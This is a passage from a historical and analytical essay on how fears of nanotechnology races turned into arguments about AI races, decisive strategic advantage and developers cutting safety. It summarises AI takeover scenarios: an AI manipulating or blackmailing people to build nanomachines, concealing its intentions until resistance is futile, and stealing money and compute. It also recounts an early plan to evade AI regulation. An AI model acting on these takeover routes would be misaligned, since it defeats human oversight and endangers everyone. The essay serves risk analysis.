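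His haste also affected his politics. He wanted Singularitarians (his name for people working towards the Singularity) to oppose any regulation of AI development, and to evade the rules if that failed. He mentioned Australia and, if necessary, China as places to move the project. In his ideal scenario, companies that rented out supercomputers would either share the belief or "turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. These suggestions are hard to defend unless one believes the alternative is the end of the world.

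Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000. He added a note to the *Plan* declaring much of it obsolete, because he now thought a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources and no open-source industry. Speed was still important. The Institute published a guess that its AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", close to Yudkowsky's deadline for nanotechnology.

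In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel concludes that the fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute. Garfinkel was collecting Yudkowsky's bad predictions and admitted that his selection was biased, but the *Plan* supports him on this point. The *Plan* also gives other motives, and Yudkowsky would have wanted to build a superintelligence anyway, though perhaps not by 2010.

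### A decision with a term missing

The appendix to the *Plan* also gives a small example of how to choose between actions. Each action leads to various futures F with probabilities P(F), and each future has a value V(F). The value of an action is Σ P(F) · V(F), and one chooses the action with the highest value. In the example, action 1 gives a 30 percent chance of nanowar and a 50 percent chance of a Singularity, while action 2 gives a 20 percent chance of nanowar and a 45 percent chance of a Singularity.

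Which action is better depends on how bad a nanowar would be. Let a Singularity be worth 1, a future with neither event be worth 0, and a nanowar be worth N. Action 1 is then worth 0.5 + 0.3N and action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.2N. Action 2 is better when N is below −0.5, meaning a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. Most people who think nanowar means extinction would presumably agree that it is that bad, and would accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of a Singularity to make nanowar ten points less likely.

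Yudkowsky's other beliefs complicate this. In an essay that Garfinkel quotes, he held that civilisation has only two stable end states, superintelligence and extinction, so a future with neither only postpones the outcome. Action 1 leaves 20 percent of futures undecided and action 2 leaves 35 percent. If a fraction r of the undecided futures eventually reach a Singularity, action 2 produces more Singularities in total when 0.45 + 0.35r is greater than 0.5 + 0.2r, or when r is above one third. The choice then depends on how well humanity would do with more time, and not on the value of N. Yudkowsky thought humanity would do badly, and forecast that a world without intervention would end in destruction by nanotechnological weapons.

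Both calculations count every Singularity as a success. Suppose instead that a superhuman AI turns out well with probability q, that a hostile AI is as worthless as a nanowar, and that we ignore the undecided futures. Action 1 is then worth 0.5 × q. Action 2 is worth 0.45 × q if its AI is equally likely to turn out well, but action 2 may be slower because the builders are taking more care. In that case, their care outweighs the lost speed if it makes q more than a ninth larger, for example by raising it from 50 percent to 56 percent.

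Yudkowsky knew that an AI might be hostile. In March 1999 he described how "Powers", the list's word for superintelligent beings, would treat humanity as "a fifty-fifty coinflip". It is unclear whether his 30 percent chance of survival already included the coin flip. If it did not, the chance of a good outcome was about 15 percent. About a week after the *Plan* appeared, den Otter proposed that they assume a 50 percent chance of AIs causing human extinction, and Yudkowsky answered, "That's good enough for me!"

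Yudkowsky was cheerful about these odds because he thought the alternatives were far worse. In the same message, he estimated that a good outcome through AI was ten times as likely as all other good outcomes combined. On that estimate, the probability of a friendly AI could fall from 50 percent to 5 percent and a good outcome through AI would still be as likely as all the others combined. He therefore told den Otter to want an AI Power "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

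Brown replied that humanity had a very good chance of surviving nanotechnology without an early seed AI. This removes most of the reason for accepting a coin flip. Brown still wanted to go faster, because he thought the Singularity was unlikely to be bad and each year of delay meant more people dying of old age. Two people with opposite forecasts gave the same advice, which suggests that list members' enthusiasm for speed did not depend entirely on their fear of nanowar.

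Yudkowsky left out the possibility that haste would lower q. He argued that if AI-based Powers were hostile, Powers that had started out as human beings would almost certainly be hostile too. On this view the danger comes from superintelligence itself, so builders can do little about it and waiting doesn't help. Once builders can affect how safe an AI is, each month saved may make it less safe, and the case for rushing needs an estimate of that added risk.

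### Bostrom and the order of arrival

Bostrom had raised the underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky more than a year before the *Plan*. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) defended the idea that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings will be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." Some very intelligent people are very wicked, he argued, and he saw no level of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. The next day, Bostrom (1998) explained that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms and how they intended to apply them, but he still wanted its builders to give it a moral system. For Bostrom, then, q depended partly on the builders.

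He nevertheless preferred to get superintelligence early. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against many other threats. Humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that there would be less time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. Getting nanotechnology first, on the other hand, would do little to make superintelligence safer. (He was also arguing there for what he called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.)

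*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk. Care and speed conflict, and the paper did not say how much speed to give up for how much care.

Let a be the probability that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and n the probability that nanotechnology does so if it comes first. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity survives with probability 1 − a. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, with probability (1 − n)(1 − a). The first probability is larger however dangerous superintelligence is. For example, if n is 30 percent and a is 50 percent, humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving if superintelligence comes first and a 35 percent chance if nanotechnology does.

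Bostrom repeated this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and pointed out that it holds only if *a* is the same in both cases. If people use the extra years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, *a* goes down. In the example, letting nanotechnology come first becomes the better choice if the delay reduces *a* from 50 percent to below about 29 percent. Nobody in 2000 or 2014 could show or rule out that extra time would reduce *a* that much.

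Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. Humanity runs a state risk, such as the risk of asteroid strikes, for as long as it remains in a vulnerable condition, so the danger adds up over time. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and the total need not grow with the time spent preparing. Creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk, which gives its builders a reason to prepare thoroughly. A world in which many countries own military replicators would face a state risk and would have good reason to leave that condition quickly. Yudkowsky's early argument was almost entirely about escaping the danger from replicators.

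Waiting for nanotechnology might raise the risk from AI rather than lower it. As Yudkowsky's own fallback plan illustrates, if nanotechnology supplied enormously powerful computers, people could build crude AI by brute force without understanding it well. This is a better argument for Bostrom's preference for superintelligence first than the claim that nanotechnology was about to arrive.

### From rushing AI to fearing it

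Yudkowsky came to share Bostrom's view of builders' responsibility in stages. In January 1999, Brown worried about what would happen to the AI project if a truck hit its founder halfway through. Yudkowsky assured him that an AI's sanity was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. He believed he had already written down most of the major precautions, and that Brown could probably build a sane AI by consulting Yudkowsky's web page.

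Two years later he no longer thought a web page would be enough. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to describe the design features and mental architecture that would make an AI benevolent. He treated whether such a mind would be helpful or hostile as a separate question from how to create one, and examined how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. He now saw benevolence as an engineering problem that he expected to solve, a major departure from the idea that a superintelligence would discover morality for itself. He still assumed that the institute would build the AI.

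Yudkowsky dates the more painful change to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a post from a series about his early mistakes, he recalls looking back that year at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing how badly wrong he had been. He also describes another would-be AI builder who, once Yudkowsky had persuaded him to take the problem seriously, exclaimed that he had almost destroyed the world.

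This changes the answer to his old calculation but not its form. If a hurried AI has an even chance of being friendly, doubling the chance of finishing first doubles the chance of a good outcome. But if it is almost certain to kill everyone, finishing first is worth almost nothing, and more speed can't make up for that.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing against other people's haste. In the comments on his post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he replied to Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that AI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. They told him, "If you delay, someone else will take the prize!" He had once said much the same about Zyvex, but he now thought that a team which finished first with an AI it did not understand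 would have won nothing.

Yudkowsky also had to give up a pro-technology outlook that was older than his belief in the race. In *Raised in Technophilia*, from the same series, he describes reading the pro-technology writer Jerry Pournelle at nine and growing up with a clear idea of who the good guys and bad guys were. He quotes his father's joke that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, which he had also used in the *Plan* to argue that people who want to slow technology down always turn out to be mistaken. He had already made an exception for nanotechnology because he feared it, but the remedy he proposed was a more powerful technology, so he could keep most of his old outlook until he made an exception for AI too.

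What happened to Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology is less clear. Fearing AI more was not in itself a reason to think nanowar less likely. If he had still expected nanotechnology to destroy the world by 2010, slowing down to make AI safe would not have prevented extinction, so he also had to lose confidence in that deadline. By 2008 he had largely accepted Brown's view of the design bottleneck. Garfinkel could not establish when Yudkowsky stopped believing extinction was imminent, and found no explicit account of what he had learned from that belief. Yudkowsky's website did tell readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, which includes the *Plan* and *Creating Friendly AI*, as the work of a different person with the same name.

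### Did others make the same move?

Several people moved from nanotechnology risk to AI risk, but there is much less evidence about why. Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote a proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a small group concerned with human survival, on defending the world against hostile replicators. Vassar became president of the Singularity Institute in 2009. Michael Anissimov, who had written about the dangers of molecular manufacturing for years, became the institute's media director. Both had been interested in superintelligence while still working on nanotechnology, so their moves show a change of emphasis more clearly than a change of mind. Neither seems to have left a record like Yudkowsky's of wanting to rush AI and then regretting it.

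The two people who had done most to develop the nanotechnology side of the argument also turned to AI, but they worried about different things. Gubrud campaigned against autonomous weapons, a cause close to his original concern with military instability. Drexler joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, where he published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019. It argued that advanced AI was more likely to develop as a large collection of specialised services than as the single self-improving mind that Yudkowsky had once hoped to build in time.

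## How did the idea of a decisive lead pass to AI?

The idea of a decisive lead passed to AI when people who knew the argument about assemblers replaced self-replication with self-improvement. Drexler expected the first state with assemblers to win because its machines could build more machines. In the AI version, the first project with a good enough AI wins because the AI can improve itself. Yudkowsky argued this way in the 2000s, and Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both also kept nanotechnology in the argument because it offered a way for a very clever program to gain power over the physical world.

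### Bostrom's argument

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. That requires much more than being ahead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and people still disagree about whether it could have dominated the world.

In Bostrom's account, whether an AI project could get that far ahead depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. If it lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none is likely to dominate. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. For comparison,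 Bostrom listed Cold War technology races, in which the lead varied widely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, but the United States launched a satellite only four months after Sputnik.

A takeoff can last longer than the gap between the leader and its rival and still produce a winner. Bostrom imagined a year-long takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, until what he called the crossover. The AI then does most of the work and reaches superintelligence in three more months. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

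If both projects take equally long to reach the crossover, and going from there to superintelligence takes less time than the leader's head start, the leader will finish before its rival reaches the crossover. This is true however long the projects take to reach the crossover, so we can infer little about who will win from a slow start.

Bostrom expected the final stage to be fast because, after the crossover, the AI would supply most of the effort to improve itself, and each gain would add to the effort available for the next one. He modelled the rate of improvement as the skilled effort applied to the system divided by the system's resistance to further improvement.

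### Self-improvement in the place of self-replication

| | Assemblers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of machines | The ability of the system, and the number of copies |
| Why it grows | Machines build more machines | A better AI is better at improving AI |
| Doubling time | Constant while materials last | May shrink or lengthen |
| Source of weapon designs | Engineers, working in advance | The AI |
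| What limits growth | Materials, energy and heat | Harder problems and scarce computing power |
| How a rival catches up | Its own breakthrough, or a stolen replicator | Its own breakthrough, or a stolen program |

The change removed Brown's objection to Drexler, because a superintelligent AI could do the design work that an assembler cannot. This is probably the main reason Yudkowsky could accept the objection to nanotechnology without becoming less worried about AI.

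But Drexler had better evidence for his growth mechanism. Bacteria copy themselves, so nobody doubts that self-replication is possible, whatever they think of assemblers. There is no comparable example in nature of a mind that repeatedly redesigns itself. Yudkowsky saw this as the reason to expect something new. Evolution had produced brains, and brains had produced science, but neither process had redesigned itself much, so he concluded that past growth rates were a poor guide to what an AI could do.

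In 2008 he illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose engineers make computers faster at a steady exponential rate, and then suppose that the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. Every improvement in the hardware now makes the engineers think faster. If y is the amount of research time that the engineers have experienced, and t is ordinary time, then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

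Here C is a constant set by the starting conditions, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C. If computer speed would otherwise double every two years, this happens after about 2.9 years. Yudkowsky meant that growth would be faster than exponential for as long as the engineers could keep finding improvements, not that it would actually become infinite.

His critics could reply that improvements get harder to find. Suppose an AI of ability I improves at a rate proportional to I^a. If a is 1, growth is exponential, as with replicators. If a is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if a is less than 1, each takes longer. When a is one half, for example, ability grows with the square of time, and other values between 0 and 1 give similar growth. This growth neither fizzles out nor explodes, so Yudkowsky overstated his case when he argued that a self-improving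 AI would almost certainly do one or the other because a smooth takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

Partial automation also helps more in AI research than in a factory, which cannot multiply freely until it can make all its own parts. If AI does 99 percent of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes a hundred times faster. A seven-week lead then equals more than 13 years of work at the old speed. Yudkowsky gave a more extreme case in which copies of human minds run on nanocomputers at ten thousand times human speed, and a team fifty minutes ahead has almost a year of extra thinking time.

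### How nanotechnology became the AI's means of power

To conquer anything, a program needs factories, weapons or people who will follow its instructions, and all of these are slow compared with a computer. In his chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested how an AI could end this dependence in about a week.

The AI first works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It e-mails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the material and post it, and it gets somebody to mix the vials by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions, as a ribosome does. The AI might send these instructions as sound through a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. It uses this machine to build better ones until it has self-replicating nanotechnology. If the AI thought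 a million times faster than a human, it could do about 19,000 years of human thinking in the week.

This is close to Drexler's original route from proteins to assemblers, except that the AI replaces a generation of engineers. The roles were reversed in Yudkowsky's 1999 writing, where nanotechnology was the threat and AI was the way to beat it.

Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, thought that this put too much weight on intelligence. He told Yudkowsky that it "might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world." Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes are already fairly general molecular factories, and that they can replicate. Hanson's reply was that a week-old box with no visible effect on the world would have to know how to build a small industry more powerful than everyone else's. He has the better of this exchange. That ribosomes exist shows that molecular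 machines are possible, but not that anyone could design a new kind correctly without years of experiments. (Whether Drexler's kind is possible at all is a further doubt.)

Bostrom included the mail-order scenario in *Superintelligence* and built a longer takeover story around it. In that story, an AI improves itself, hides its intentions while it prepares, and acts openly only when resistance would be useless. It might spread replicators around the world at concentrations too low to detect, and at a set time these would build tiny nerve gas factories or mosquito-sized robots. Bostrom also described an AI that manipulates financial markets, captures political processes or hacks existing weapons. He thought these methods might be needlessly slow, so in his account nanotechnology speeds up a takeover but is not essential to it.

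Yudkowsky was still using the protein story in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, a widely read list of reasons for pessimism, the mixed proteins build a first nanofactory, which then makes diamond-like "bacteria" that kill everyone at once. He presented this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would probably think of something better.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, relies much less on nanotechnology. In its central story, an AI called Sable makes much of its progress through stolen money, computing power, persuasion and human helpers, and then through an engineered virus that causes cancer. Advanced molecular machines appear late in the story, after the AI has won. Yudkowsky and Soares still cite living cells as evidence that such machines are possible. But their main argument is that nobody can predict the method an AI would use, just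 as a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing its winning moves.

This makes the argument harder to refute, because showing that one method wouldn't work leaves all the others. It also makes it much harder to estimate how long an AI would need to turn its intellectual lead into physical power. In the mail-order scenario, this takes less than a week. If the AI has to work through ordinary factories and human helpers, it might take years, and the lead has to last that long or stay hidden. A short lead therefore matters much more to someone who expects nanotechnology than to someone who doesn't.

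### Hanson's objection

Hanson had argued against the idea of a sudden local winner since 1999, at first about nanotechnology and AI together. In his essay *Dreams of Autarky*, he complained that futurists imagine systems that can do without the rest of the world, such as Drexler's factories, which would need no suppliers, or a small group with a self-improving technology, which would need no outside ideas. Real economies had been moving the other way for centuries, because people can do more by specialising and trading than by trying to do everything themselves.

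Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on a shared blog in 2008. *Friendly Teams* (Hanson, 2008) used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. By 1962 Engelbart had seen that computers could help people make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team introduced the world to the mouse, videoconferencing and e-mail. If any small group was going to improve its own tools until it outgrew everyone else, it should have been this one, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

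He accepted that AI could bring explosive growth. He thought the world economy might one day double every week to every month, and that the change might begin within a century. But he doubted that one project could keep the growth to itself. Competitors copy what they see, hire each other's staff and buy each other's products, and copying gets easier as an industry settles on common standards. He argued that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, such as life itself, largely because information had come to leak more easily.

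Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI project's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought would be "nowhere near enough". He was right about small teams. One that cost $1 million a year would then do the equivalent of $1 trillion of ordinary work, less than 2 percent of the world economy in 2008. But a project that spends $10 billion a year, as the largest AI companies now do, would need to become only about ten thousand times as effective, which takes between 13 and 14 doublings, to match a $100 trillion world economy. The objection gets weaker as the leading projects get bigger, although bigger projects are also much harder to hide.

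### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had never controlled most of what it depended on. It bought its chips and electricity from others and could not improve them. Better tools also left its members' brains unchanged, a limit that an AI able to rewrite its own program would not have.

He also doubted that AI projects could share much even if they wanted to. Two AIs with different designs might both learn to recognise an apple, but neither could use the other's internal representation of it. Improvements would mostly stay within the project that made them and build on one another there. Hanson replied that early designs vary wildly in every young technology until people find out what works and converge on it, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

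When Hanson complained that talk of winner-take-all technologies could provoke the conflict it described, Yudkowsky distinguished AI from nanotechnology more sharply than before. He thought nanotechnology would probably produce a winner only if its developers kept their results from one another. With AI, he thought somebody might be able to take over the world even if everyone shared their results, because one further insight could put a single project too far ahead for the others to catch up.

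Yudkowsky's last argument applied even if no single AI won. If thousands of AIs traded improvements, as Hanson expected, and none got far ahead, human brains still could not use the improvements, so people would fall behind the AIs as a group. Yudkowsky expected the AIs to find it easy and profitable to get rid of humans, but Hanson thought they would be reluctant to rob humans because that would weaken the property rights and contracts they relied on to keep peace among themselves. Their disagreement was now about politics rather than technology, and neither could offer much evidence about the politics of AIs.

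Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Yudkowsky led the vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it.

Since then AI has developed in ways that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected. Hanson was right that the leading projects would converge on similar designs and that "content", meaning what a system has learned, would matter enormously. But he admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and AI systems did not end up getting their content that way. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth in expecting one system that could learn many jobs rather than a large population of specialists. But he suspected that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough for a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, and the best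 systems have needed huge data centres.

Yudkowsky said in advance that it would count somewhat against his view if programmers with only partial understanding pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability, with the AI doing little to improve itself. Much of the progress since has looked like that. But he expected the intelligence explosion to begin when an AI could do AI research as well as people, so smooth progress up to that point cannot settle what happens after it.

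### What would a short lead in AI be worth?

If Hanson is right that knowledge leaks, the leading AI project should seldom be far ahead of the next. While progress stays steady, a short lead is strong evidence against a decisive advantage. If the leader is seven weeks ahead and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the same formula that applied to assemblers makes the leader only about 1.3 times as capable as its nearest rival, which is too small an advantage for one country to conquer another. Even a project four months behind would be half as capable as the leader.

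If the ability began to double every week, the same seven-week lead would amount to a factor of 128 in ability, because each week would bring much more progress. In Bostrom's example, the leader reaches superintelligence before its rival reaches the crossover only if going from the crossover to superintelligence takes less than seven weeks. That condition is much harder to meet than it would be with a lead of several years, but it is well within what Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

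Leads might also grow, because a leader that saw a takeoff coming could stop publishing research and releasing products, both of which teach rivals a good deal. It would then have to prevent theft, since a rival with enough computers could run a stolen copy of the AI.

If the leading projects were only weeks apart, luck would largely determine which was ahead when an abrupt takeoff began. A project that led beforehand could not count on winning, and a company in second or third place would have good reason to keep going.

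### Would a lead in AI win a war?

To dominate, the leader also needs abilities that work against armed opponents, some of whom have nuclear weapons. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how dangerous a race would be. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues directly against the idea of a decisive military advantage.

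Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To escape it, a state would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed an enemy's nuclear forces or a defence that stopped every warhead. Both are extremely complicated, and nobody can rehearse them against a real enemy. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

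A superintelligence might design a flawless first strike, but the government that ordered it would have to trust an untested plan and would lose cities if it failed. Gubrud had made much the same argument about assemblers in 1997.

This is a strong argument about one state attacking another. It is weaker against Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which the attacker may be an AI that has no cities to lose and does not reveal that a conflict has begun. Fearon thinks AGI is more likely to threaten countries by helping small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or by helping people turn a society against itself. Neither would give the leading state control of the world, but either could do great harm even to a country that nobody can safely invade.

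Governments might also act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, correct or not. A government that thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it with a first strike might attack beforehand. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gives a similar warning. Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest during a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have.

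The defence ministries Gubrud wrote about had some idea of what to fear, because Drexler had described what assemblers were supposed to build. Kreps and colleagues note that several contributors to their collection describe a competition for an AGI-enabled weapon that remains undefined. A government that doesn't know what the weapon is cannot work out how far behind it can safely fall.

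## Does racing make developers cut safety?

Competition gives developers a reason to cut safety, because precautions take time that a rival can use to get ahead. If each developer cuts precautions for fear of losing to others that cut theirs, they enter a safety race to the bottom. In the nanotechnology debate, people worried about this mainly where governments might build weapons in secret. The worry is greater for AI, because a system built in a hurry might escape its developers' control. It is harder to establish how much developers actually cut, because most of the research consists of mathematical models built on the assumption that precautions slow development.

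### What haste would cost a nanotechnology programme

In the rivalry scenario from *Unbounding the Future*, nobody sets out to start an arms race. In *Policy and Prospects*, an isolated and defensive Japan builds the first device for placing molecules, without inviting foreign researchers to take part, and keeps quiet about its methods. This hardly slows anyone down. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and the US Department of Defense funds a successful project a year later. Strategists then play war games and are alarmed to keep finding ways for the leading power to disarm everyone else safely, while defences seem possible "in principle, but not in time." The programmes end up preparing for pre-emptive attack.

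In this account, the governments' secrecy leaves them unable to see what the others are doing and gains them almost no lead. The account does not involve a laboratory accident.

The accident happens in another scenario in the same chapter, in which almost everyone welcomes nanotechnology and even hobbyists rush to build assemblers. A military research group "with more cleverness than sense" makes a replicator that eats everything. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit called this scenario absurd, partly because people had already published warnings.

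They also had a technical reason to think that even hurried engineers would avoid such an accident. In a passage from the book's previous chapter, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, Ralph Merkle explains that a replicator able to live off natural materials would be harder to design and less economical than one that needs prepared parts. The chapter compares such a replicator to a car that forages for fuel in the forest. If Merkle was right, an engineer in a hurry would build the safe kind because it is easier, and a race would barely raise the risk of accidents.

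Haste was more dangerous because it left less time to prepare defences. A government could go from a working weapon to mass production "in a matter of days", whereas machines to protect people and ecosystems from novel weapons might take decades to develop. The Foresight Institute's founders and Pergamit therefore wanted regulation chiefly to gain time. Researchers could test even dangerous designs inside microscopic sealed laboratories that let out only information, and the public would get factories that could make only approved products. An arms race would use up the time gained. It would also be destabilising, since governments with less time to decide would be more tempted to strike first. The book called an arms race "terrifying and to be avoided at almost any cost", and proposed joint research programmes in which each country could see what the others were doing.

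### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999, twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson and Merkle, met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for developing molecular manufacturing safely. They were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared in April 2000. The first public version followed on 14 June.

In version 3.7 of its guidelines, published that summer, the Foresight Institute told developers that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. One way to ensure this was to make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature. The institute also said developers should encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. In 2004, it turned the guidelines into scorecards that researchers, companies and governments could use to rate their own compliance from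 0 to 5.

The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines were not binding. In *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, expected developers to sign up individually out of professional ethics. He also wanted funding agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence. The guidelines suggested cheaper insurance for organisations that complied and a competitive disadvantage, "if possible", for those that refused. This is a sensible approach to a race, because restraint is more likely to last if cutting corners brings no advantage. But it depended on insurers, funders and governments, none of which had agreed to take part.

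*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006, sixth draft) takes its main precedent from the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA. Privately funded biologists kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to. It also gives a less encouraging precedent, the treaty against biological weapons, which "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry." Voluntary rules may work among scientists who want their colleagues' approval, but they do little to stop a government that is hiding a weapons programme, and the nanotechnology race people feared was between governments.

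The drafters did not endorse a treaty either. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. Merkle called for vigorous research in democratic countries to "pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". He thus supported both safety rules and speed, but the fear of rivals that led him to favor speed also makes safety rules hard to keep. Jacobstein conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". Nobody built a replicator, so no developer had to choose between following the guidelines and winning the race.

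### Why the careless might lead

Shulman and Armstrong set out the AI version of the argument in an abstract for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argued that an AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, but most of the benefit would go to whoever finished first, so each competitor would accept more risk than is good for humanity as a whole.

Shulman and Armstrong also gave reasons to expect safety and speed to conflict. Developers who give an AI more computing power can run it faster or make many more copies of it. This speeds up progress, but people can no longer supervise the AI in any detail. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the lead would tend to go to whoever was most optimistic about the danger or cared least about it.

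This can happen even if the competitors' estimates of the risk are right on average. Suppose five equally able projects face a true risk of 30 percent, and their directors put it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The director who estimates 10 percent has the least reason to spend time on precautions, so that project probably moves fastest. The others may then hurry to keep up, although they think the risk is higher.

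Shulman and Armstrong thought the AI race differed from the nuclear race in an important way, because building AI could itself be catastrophic, before anyone used it as a weapon. The nearest nuclear parallel is the Manhattan Project scientists' concern that a test might ignite the atmosphere, which they judged extremely improbable after informal calculations. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because of a serious risk to the whole world.

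### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

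Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D. Its chance of success would then be just under s − D, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore stays behind if

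s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

If the lead (D) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.4 and lowers the probability of disaster to 60 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 instead would have the same effect.

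In the second case, the outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, but the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. Both would gain from an agreement they could rely on. But when e is 1, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree.

In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, and it cuts safety because a rival is close behind. Every team knows the true risk, so no team gets ahead by underestimating it. The outcome is worse if the rival is Shulman and Armstrong's careless competitor, which believes precautions are unnecessary and will overtake whenever it can. To make overtaking impossible, the leader has to lower its safety level, s, to the size of its lead, D. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster goes back up from 60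 to 80 percent, the same as with maximum enmity.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues' least expected finding was that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters a great deal and cutting corners gains little. With µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

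| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When every team knows every team's capability, even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. Full information is still safer in some cases. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent under full information and 78 percent under private information.

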